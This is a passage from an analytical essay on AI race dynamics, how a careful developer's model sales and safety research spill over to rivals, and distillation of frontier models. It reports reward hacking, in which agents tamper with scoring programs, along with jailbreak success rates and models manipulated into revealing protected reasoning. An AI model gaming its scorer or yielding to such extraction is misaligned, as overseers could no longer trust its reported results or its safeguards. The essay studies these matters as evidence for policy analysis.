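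On this view, selling today's models harms safety less than selling much stronger ones later would. But it is possible to give the final period too much weight. The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses the claim that most safety work will happen at "crunch time" and that present work is marginal. The claim is reasonable if early human work only adds to the output of later AI researchers, who will produce far more. But early months are worth much more than their direct output if a good research direction found today multiplies what those AI researchers achieve.

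### Several rivals

With several rivals, the deadline depends on whichever arrives first, and a sale can change which one that is. Suppose rival A would need 24 months without the sale. It already has good AI models, so buying a better one speeds it up by a factor of only 1.1. Rival B would need 30 months, but it has plenty of chips and only second-rate models, so the purchase speeds it up by a factor of 1.6. After the sale, A arrives in 21.8 months and B in 18.8. The deadline moves from 24 months to 18.8, the same change as if there were a single rival and it sped up by a factor of 1.28.

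Part of B's speed-up only made up for its being six months behind. If B had sped up by a factor of only 1.2, it would have arrived in 25 months, and selling to B would not have changed the deadline. So the developer can safely help a laggard up to a point, if it knows roughly how far behind the laggard is.

The other rivals still matter because they influence how hard everyone competes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares races with different numbers of laboratories. Two racing laboratories put 11% of their computing power into capabilities research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three put in 50% and face 75%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face 81%. With each extra laboratory, the others have one more competitor to take the prize from, and each bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. The 75% is an input taken from a scenario,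 not an estimate, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the percentages. Spillover that lets one more company compete at the frontier can therefore raise the danger even if that company never finishes first.

### If the careful developer gets there first

So far the deadline has been when the rival reaches the dangerous level. A careful developer that leads the field may instead get there first, stop, and use its lead for safety research. The forum post *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* describes a simple version of this plan. A cautious coalition keeps a lead of X months until going further would carry a significant risk of an AI takeover, then stops all capabilities work and puts everything into alignment.

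Alignment research could progress very quickly during the months of the pause. The post assumes that 100 tokens from the AI model produce as much alignment progress as one second of a human researcher's work, and it estimates that the hardware that trained the model could generate about 20 million tokens per second. On these figures, the model would match the output of 200,000 human researchers, though all of the work would depend on the same model's judgement.

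Spillover hurts this plan more than the offset formula suggests, because a lead is the difference between two arrival times. Suppose that without AI, the careful developer would reach the threshold in 24 months and the rival in 30, a lead of 6 months. If AI makes the developer's capabilities research 1.8 times as fast, the developer arrives in 13.3 months. A rival whose own models make its research 1.3 times as fast arrives in 23.1 months, which leaves 9.7 months for a pause. If the developer sells the rival a better model that raises its speed-up to 1.6, the rival arrives in 18.8 months and the pause shrinks to 5.4. The sale makes the rival's arrival about 19% earlier but shortens the pause by about 44%. To make up for that, the revenue would have to raise safety output during the pause by about 80%, compared with 14% in the earlier example.

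A developer that stops can avoid some of this loss by also no longer selling new models, so that the rival has to cover the remaining distance with the help it already has. But this only works if the leader actually stops. Carlsmith notes that people have good reason to doubt a strategy of racing to the brink and promising to stop at the last moment, since the race builds momentum.

### What race models add

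The offset formula treats everyone's behaviour as fixed. Economists and political scientists have built models in which competitors choose how careful to be and where a speed-up also changes those choices.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them, so at *e* = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

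Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best one leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader works at safety level *q*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own level to just below *q* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *q*(1 − *e*). Cutting corners doesn't pay as long as

*q* − Δ ≤ *q*(1 − *e*), or *q* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore works at a safety level of Δ/*e*, the lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. More precautions would tempt the runner-up to overtake. If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If spillover halves the lead, the chance rises to 80%.

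Spillover can therefore do harm in two ways. In the offset formula, a shorter lead leaves less time for safety research. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it also makes the leader use fewer of the precautions it already knows about. This result is harsh partly because Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same preferences, so no team is careful by conviction.

The chance of disaster also depends on how much the teams' capabilities vary. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is low, the teams are close together and skimping on safety decides who wins. With two teams, full enmity and public capabilities, the formulas give a 42% chance of disaster at μ = 2 and 67% at μ = 1. An AI model that speeds up research and that everyone can buy could have a similar effect, by giving every team much the same engineering ability.

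Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. At μ = 2, again with two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability and 33% if each knows only its own. It rises to 42% if each knows both, because a team that can see a close competitor behind it has a reason to hurry.

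### When a narrower gap makes a race safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider lead always makes the winner safer. The effect of a lead is less simple in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), because the competitor that is behind can gamble before catching up.

The paper describes two states racing to deploy a risky technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period has some chance of moving up a level. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At level 3, a state can deploy safely and is sure to succeed if it gets to go first. Below level 3, a more powerful version gives a better chance of winning but a higher risk of disaster. A disaster has a value of −1 for both states, and losing the race has a value of −*e*, where *e* is less than 1. Where several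 outcomes are possible, the paper looks at the least risky one, so it describes a fairly cautious race.

The paper then compares a gap, where one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1, to a tie at level 2. The result depends on *e* multiplied by how well level 1 technology works.

- If the product is very low, both states wait for the safe version, and neither a gap nor a tie carries any risk.
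- If it is moderate, the laggard doesn't think a gamble is worthwhile and waits until it draws level. Then both states deploy, so closing the gap makes the race riskier.
- If it is high, the laggard deploys technology it barely understands, because that gives it a real chance of avoiding a costly defeat. If it catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful with less risk, so closing the gap makes the race safer.

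This pattern holds under certain conditions, such as the cautious version carrying little risk, but Stafford and colleagues found similar results in several variants of the model, including one with more than two competitors. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes the dangerous laggard as highly adversarial and not far behind.

A hopeless laggard is therefore less of a worry until help makes it a contender. The developer that gains most from buying access, one with many chips and second-rate models, is likely to be a capable laggard already. Under high enmity, it would be safer if it drew fully level, but a purchase will seldom take it that far, because the seller keeps a newer model for its own staff. Part of the gap closes, and the laggard now has a better chance of winning a gamble. (This applies the model loosely, since its competitors are states seeking military or political advantage. Two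 companies in the same country probably feel less enmity than two rival states, which makes the moderate case, where a closer race is riskier, the more relevant one for them.)

Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game about an AI race. A safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe one 1.5 steps, but each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. In data from 338 people, players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. The best predictor of an unsafe choice, though, was whether the opponent had just made one.

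This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence for spillover. The experiment supported neither of the hypotheses Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, and they found these patterns in exploratory analyses afterwards. The effect of being ahead after both players had chosen safely was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The players also risked only their own payoff, whereas a careless AI developer endangers everyone.

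### Do competitors use safety gains to go faster?

Safety research can itself change how fast competitors go. Stafford and colleagues give an example with two competing states and an enmity of 0.3. When the most powerful version of the technology has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states hold back. If researchers reduce that chance to below about 17%, both states always deploy it, and the overall danger goes up. Further improvements then reduce the danger, because both states are already deploying the technology.

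*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a milder version of this effect. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the three laboratories kept their old speed. But they respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capabilities research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements tested in the paper, this kind of speed-up cancelled between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. A developer that doubles its alignment throughput may therefore reduce the danger by less than the offset formula implies, even if its model gives rivals no direct help.

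*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by jointly holding back so that safety keeps up. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is, of the two. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less by waiting for safety to catch up. But even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out racing.

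Here too, firms can race less when they are level than when one is ahead. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance past the threshold, then waits for either safety or its rival to catch up. Firms that are level pause together, unless they have already gone too far past the threshold.

Hidden progress makes this restraint harder to sustain. If a firm's capabilities become visible only when it releases a model, it can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. Keeping the best models for internal use reduces spillover, but by this reasoning it also weakens the basis for mutual restraint.

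In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms compete over time and stopping is permanent. At high enough risk, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees at once when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, but if the news travels too slowly, both may race until disaster. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found information dangerous, but their teams choose a safety level only once, while firms that compete over time can see restraint and return it. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* face a coordination problem, which is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race even if it knew that the other had stopped. The paper quotes Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, saying in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if every competitor did.

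Complete spillover might end the race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, laboratories that publish every capability finding immediately share one frontier. No laboratory can get ahead, so none gains commercially by hurrying, and they slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. Real spillover is far from complete. Findings spread late, laboratories keep some of them private, and each still has a lead to protect.

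A leader may do better by asking for something in return for its help. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping to it. When the rewards for winning are high, though, it works only if the gap between the two is moderate. A careful developer could offer access to its AI model on similar terms, whereas an ordinary sale brings in revenue but no promise of restraint.

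## Are the developers who gain less cautious, and does safety research reach them too?

The offset calculation assumes that the rival is less careful than the developer whose model it buys. Independent comparisons support this for most companies with much to gain from a better model. But even the best developers don't score well, and some of their safety methods reach rivals.

### How the developers compare

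The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from published documents, benchmark results, news reports and a company survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0.

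The table shows the overall scores and the grades in two domains. "Safety frameworks" covers a company's published rules for spotting and responding to dangerous capabilities. "Existential safety" covers the company's preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

| Developer | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
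| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have strong models of their own, so they gain little by buying access to Claude. The company most likely to gain a lot is one with plenty of chips but weaker models, which sounds more like Meta or xAI. Both score well below the top three. The reviewers also found that xAI had published no data on how well its models do AI research, so outsiders can't tell whether the company is monitoring that capability.

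The gap is narrower in existential safety, the domain most relevant to the worry about spillover. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for limiting the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate", and the reviewers found that none of the top three had an explicit safety strategy. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. Still, if a rival overtook one of these companies, a developer with hardly any plan would take the place of one with a weak plan.

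The scores depend a lot on what companies choose to publish. The institute can't verify their claims or judge how well they protect their model weights from theft. A company that works carefully but says little about it will look careless. The four companies that didn't return the survey (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) also have the four lowest scores, and answering the survey was one of the indicators. The index is decent evidence that Anthropic is more careful than xAI, but weak evidence that Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI.

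### What tests of the models add

Outside researchers can test released models without relying on the company's own account. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four closed models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Google's result is much worse than its third place in the index suggests.

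The testing company Gray Swan publishes results for many more models. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* figures for November 2026, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are low, but an attacker can try many times.

Gray Swan also measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. Reward hacking is more relevant to the worry about losing control of AI than whether a model refuses to discuss chemistry. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, with GPT-6.2 Astra lowest at 0.8%. Four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%.

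Models from the same company can differ as much as models from different ones. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate, 62.8%, while Google's newer Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The test has only 25 scenarios, so the margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5). Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

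### Safeguards in open-weight models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop cyber exploits, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models used for comparison. But it may resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

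In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American testing bodies, jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. TechInformed reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. The testers had switched off the system-level safeguards of the US closed models used for comparison, so those models' capability scores don't show how much help an ordinary customer could get from them.

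An earlier CAISI evaluation compared safeguards more directly. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, three DeepSeek models complied with 95% to 100% of harmful requests when testers used publicly known jailbreaks, while US models complied with 5% to 12%. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from their weights instead of through the company's API, so the test left out any filters DeepSeek adds to its own service. This is a fair test of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can also run it without those filters.

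All these tests mainly measure protection against misuse. How strictly a company guards against jailbreaks doesn't establish whether it would stop before training a model it couldn't control. That is harder to test, and the evidence from the most careful developers is discouraging.

### How careful is the careful developer?

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI explains, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds risk reports every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals, which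 Anthropic describes as non-binding.

Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was the collective action problem described earlier. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's warning that if others paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

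Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons in a post on the new version. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. By then, Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. The US government had shown little interest in safety rules. And some of the safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest standard of security for model weights was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

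These points are reasonable, but the commitment was supposed to hold under this kind of pressure. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. One of the index's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. However, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. As early as April 2025, OpenAI had given itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

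*The MisAnthropic Statement* came out on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself, even as it warns that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using safety as a brand, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety led the effort, and more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The signatories range from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. Some run their own AI companies, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI.

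The statement criticises Anthropic for being unsafe, not for being less safe than its rivals. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed it four months after the institute ranked Anthropic first. The two judgements are consistent if Anthropic is the best of a poor group.

If Anthropic were no more careful than its rivals, it would matter less that spillover helps them catch up, but everyone would still have less time to prepare. Anthropic's lead would also be much less valuable, and the value of that lead is most of the case for building and selling strong models. So the criticism that Anthropic is no more careful weakens its defence more than it weakens the argument about spillover.

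Anthropic dropped the pause because, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if others stopped. That argument is also awkward for a company that sells research help, since selling those developers a better model would speed them up.

### How safety methods reach rivals

Rivals can also take up a careful developer's safety research, often for free. Three examples from Anthropic show how this works in practice.

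Constitutional AI is a training method that Anthropic published in December 2022. The developer writes a list of principles. A model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picks from each pair of answers the one that follows the principles better. The developer uses those choices to train a second model to score answers, and the scores serve as the reward in further training. Rivals can use the method without access to Claude, and they have a commercial reason to do so because it replaces much of the work they would otherwise pay people to do.

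DeepSeek adopted a method from safety research mainly to improve its model's answers. In a December 2024 technical report on its V3 model, the company wrote that it had used a constitutional AI approach, with V3's own votes on its answers as feedback, and that this significantly improved V3's performance on subjective evaluations. Less than a year later, V3.1 was one of the models that CAISI found easy to jailbreak. The method applies whatever principles the developer writes down, so a developer can adopt it without adopting the caution of the developer it came from. In this case, safety research also helped capabilities somewhat, so some of what looks like safety spillover is really capabilities spillover.

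**Interpretability tools** help researchers see what is happening inside a model. A widely used one is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which usually matches a recognisable concept. Anthropic and a group of outside researchers each published work applying it to language models in autumn 2023. By the following summer, OpenAI had trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind had released a large set of them for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. In 2025 Anthropic released code for tracing how features combine to produce an answer.

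In these cases, companies adopted the research within a year, but they already employed interpretability researchers. A laboratory has to train new autoencoders for each of its models, and it needs people who can tell a meaningful feature from a misleading one. It also has to act on what it finds because, as one of the index's reviewers pointed out, detecting a problem doesn't prevent it.

Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, automates the search for bad behaviour in AI models. A researcher describes a situation in plain language, such as an agent that discovers fraud at the company it works for. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the tools and documents that the tested model sees, and tries over many turns to draw out deception or other misconduct. A judge model scores the transcripts so that people know which to read first.

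Petri needs only API access to the model under test, so outsiders can audit models whose developers never do. Anthropic's first run covered 14 models from several companies, and the UK's AI Security Institute had already used an early version. Use by a government tester doesn't show that rival developers use Petri, though. They could run it privately, so a lack of public reports is poor evidence either way.

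Company safety policies have spread too. OpenAI published a similar framework three months after Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind published one after eight months. Anthropic says some companies have also added classifiers similar to its own that detect requests about biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The retreat from pause commitments suggests that weaker versions of these policies can spread as well.

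### Why help with capabilities spreads more easily

A rival can buy access to a coding agent and have its engineers using it the same day. The rival's managers don't need to share any of the seller's views, because the faster work is worth the price of the subscription.

A safety method usually burdens the company that adopts it, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A classifier that screens for biological weapons uses computing power on every request and sometimes blocks a legitimate scientist. Careful testing can delay a release. These burdens can be manageable, and Anthropic says its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons came at a reasonable cost. But even modest savings from skipping such measures give a company a small advantage over those that adopt them.

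FAR.AI's results suggest that ignorance isn't the main obstacle to better safeguards. Along with its leaderboard, FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use in their products. Google and xAI, whose models took so little to break, almost certainly had the engineers to do better, so they probably gave the work a lower priority.

Some safety work is commercially useful to the company that does it. Customers don't want an agent that deletes a colleague's files to hit a target, so every developer has a reason to reduce reward hacking. Methods for doing so should spread almost as easily as capabilities do. Protections that mainly benefit outsiders are more likely to need a legal requirement, and so far such requirements have had a clearer effect on what companies publish than on what they do. As deadlines in the US and EU approached, five of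 the nine companies in the index published or updated fuller frameworks, but the reviewers found that these often lacked measurable thresholds and independent audits.

A model that speeds up AI research could also narrow the difference in safety work between developers. A rival's engineers can ask Claude to build a classifier or set up Petri, as well as to speed up a training run. This makes safety work cheaper and reduces the skill it takes, but it helps much less when a company has little interest in doing that work.

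### What slow adoption does to the offset

The offset formula counts all the safety work that the careful developer finishes before the rival arrives. If the rival takes *d* months to put a new finding into practice, anything finished in the last *d* months comes too late for its system. The work that counts is then

useful safety work = *s*(*T*/*r* − *d*).

With *T* = 24 and a six-month delay, roughly midway between OpenAI's three months and Google DeepMind's eight, 18 months of safety work reach the rival in time if no one has AI help. If the careful developer's model doubles its alignment throughput and makes the rival's research 1.6 times as fast, the rival arrives after 15 months, and the useful work is still 2 × (15 − 6) = 18 months. The gain therefore disappears at *r* = 1.6, whereas without the delay it would last until *r* = 2. The break-even point is about 1.85 with a two-month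 delay and 1.33 with a one-year delay.

The 1.6 happens to match the earlier estimate for a rival one quarter behind Anthropic. The delay could be shorter if AI helps the rival adopt findings faster. If it shrank in proportion to the time the rest of the rival's research takes, to 3.75 months, the useful work would be 22.5 months. But AI does little to shorten a delay caused by reluctance or by waiting for a law.

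Many safety findings will never reach the rival. If the rival always adopts the same share of them, the break-even point doesn't change, because the share reduces the useful work by the same proportion with and without AI. The unadopted findings matter much more when a sale changes which developer reaches the dangerous level first. Suppose the careful developer would reach it in 16 months and the rival in 18, and AI doubles the careful developer's alignment throughput. The first dangerous system then has behind it what would have been 32 months of safety work without AI, and its builder knows how to use all of it. Now suppose a sale brings the rival's arrival forward to 15 months, and the rival adopts a quarter of the findings without delay. The careful developer has done 30 months of work by then, but the first dangerous system benefits from only 7.5 of them, plus whatever safety work the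 rival did itself.

If the developer persuaded that rival to adopt half of the findings instead of a quarter, the figure would rise to 15 months. The developer would have to double its alignment throughput again to get the same gain from research alone. Turning finished research into tools that other companies can easily use would probably take fewer resources.

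## What can a competitor copy through distillation, and how well is it prevented?

A rival that trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs keeps what its model learned even after the seller cuts off access to the stronger one, and can run its model without the seller's safeguards. Distillation can close much of the gap between a follower's model and the one it copies, especially in areas like agentic coding where the follower's own training is weak. To get further, the follower needs its own research and chips. Developers made copying harder in the second half of 2026, but their published figures mostly measure how much hidden reasoning leaks, which is only part of what distillers want.

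### How a student learns from a teacher

Researchers call the stronger model the "teacher" and the model being trained the "student". Both write text one token at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one, usually with some randomness.

In the original form of distillation, the student learns from all of these probabilities. Let *c* be the text so far, and let *P* and *Q* be the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token. At each position, training reduces

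matching loss = Σ *P*(*v* | *c*) × log [*P*(*v* | *c*) / *Q*(*v* | *c*)],

where the sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary. The loss is zero only if the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

A competitor can't do this through an API, because the API doesn't give it the full set of probabilities, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. The competitor gets only text. It sends the teacher a large set of prompts, saves the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student to predict the rest. If the teacher wrote token *y* at some position, the loss there is the cross-entropy

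text loss = −log *Q*(*y* | *c*),

which is small when the student also gave *y* a high probability.

Averaged over many samples, the text loss pushes the student towards the same probabilities as the matching loss, but each sample carries less information. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a 60% probability of being the next word, "because" 30% and "but" 10%. The matching loss uses all three figures at once. A competitor that sees only text would need about 100 samples from the same point in the text to estimate the 60% to within roughly five percentage points. The competitor rarely needs that precision, because much of what the student learns in one context carries over to similar ones.

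### Reasoning traces and grades

Current models usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer. This written work, called the reasoning trace, is more useful for training a student model than the answer alone. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, while the trace contains the choice of method, the false starts and the checks.

DeepSeek measured the value of traces in its January 2025 paper on R1. It trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, one with large-scale reinforcement learning and the other on about 800,000 samples of text from R1. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the first version got 47% right and the second got 72.6%. R1 got 79.8%. DeepSeek owned R1, so it had the complete traces, which a competitor using someone else's API usually doesn't get.

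This success surprised some researchers, because a student that imitates finished text practises only on the situations its teacher gets into and so may not learn to recover from its own mistakes. TheSequence, a machine learning newsletter, raises this objection, then describes how small models trained on reasoning traces began to check their work and try alternative approaches. Traces that include mistakes and corrections probably give the student some of the practice that polished answers don't.

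A competitor can also use the teacher as a grader. The student writes several answers to the same prompt, the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The student learns from its own answers without copying the teacher's text. A competitor can also have the teacher write practice tasks or clean up a messy dataset. Hiding the teacher's reasoning does little to stop any of this, because the competitor needs only the scores, tasks or cleaned data.

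### Can a copy overtake the original?

Plain imitation trains the student model to copy the teacher. The student's average loss in predicting the text of the teacher's answers is lowest when it gives the same probabilities as the teacher, and at that point it has nothing left to learn from the teacher this way.

A competitor can do somewhat better by running the programs a teacher writes and keeping only those that pass their tests, or by combining the best answers of several teachers. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus model, and attributes much of this to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. So a student can surpass a particular teacher, especially if the teacher's developer is slow to release a new model.

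But to surpass the best models overall, a competitor has to discover things that no teacher's outputs contain. The main way to do this today is large-scale reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that most of the computing power goes to generating the student's attempts, which another model can't do for it. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek similarly concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

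Distillation therefore mostly shortens a careful developer's lead, and only indirectly helps a follower take the lead. That help could still matter, because the distilled model may also speed up research. Suppose a rival's own models speed up its research by a factor of 1.3, buying access to a better model would raise that to 1.6, and a distilled copy raises it halfway, to 1.45. In the running example of a 24-month deadline and a doubling of alignment throughput, the copy cuts the safety work done before the rival arrives from about 37 months' worth at the unaided pace to 33. The copy helps the rival slightly less than bought access would, but a seller cannot withdraw it.

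### The campaigns that developers have reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) gave the first detailed account. It accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. (An exchange is one request and its response.) Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

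The three companies sought different capabilities from Claude. DeepSeek collected its reasoning on many kinds of task and used it as a grader for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude write answers to politically sensitive questions, worded to get past censors. Moonshot concentrated on agents, coding and computer vision, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax focused on agentic coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

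In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
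| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Some of the rise may be due to better detection, and an exchange isn't the same as a training example. Zhipu, for example, used most of its requests to clean up traces it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

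Anthropic also found that competitors used Claude to do AI research as well as to supply training data. Alibaba used it to help build reinforcement learning environments and to work on model architecture. SenseTime, another Chinese company, used it to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. These examples don't show how much faster either company worked as a result.

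OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes a smaller campaign. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing the models' protected reasoning, the internal working that OpenAI withholds from users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on July 1, then saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. By July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but wasn't sure that all of it was connected.

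In February, Google also reported a single distillation campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI sent Congress a memo that month accusing DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models.

### The US government's accusations

The White House took up the issue in April 2026 in a memorandum, NSTM-4, by Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. As quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios wrote that coordinated campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks to "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models". The memorandum treated this as a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign by China, which turned a dispute over companies' terms of service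 into a matter of national policy.

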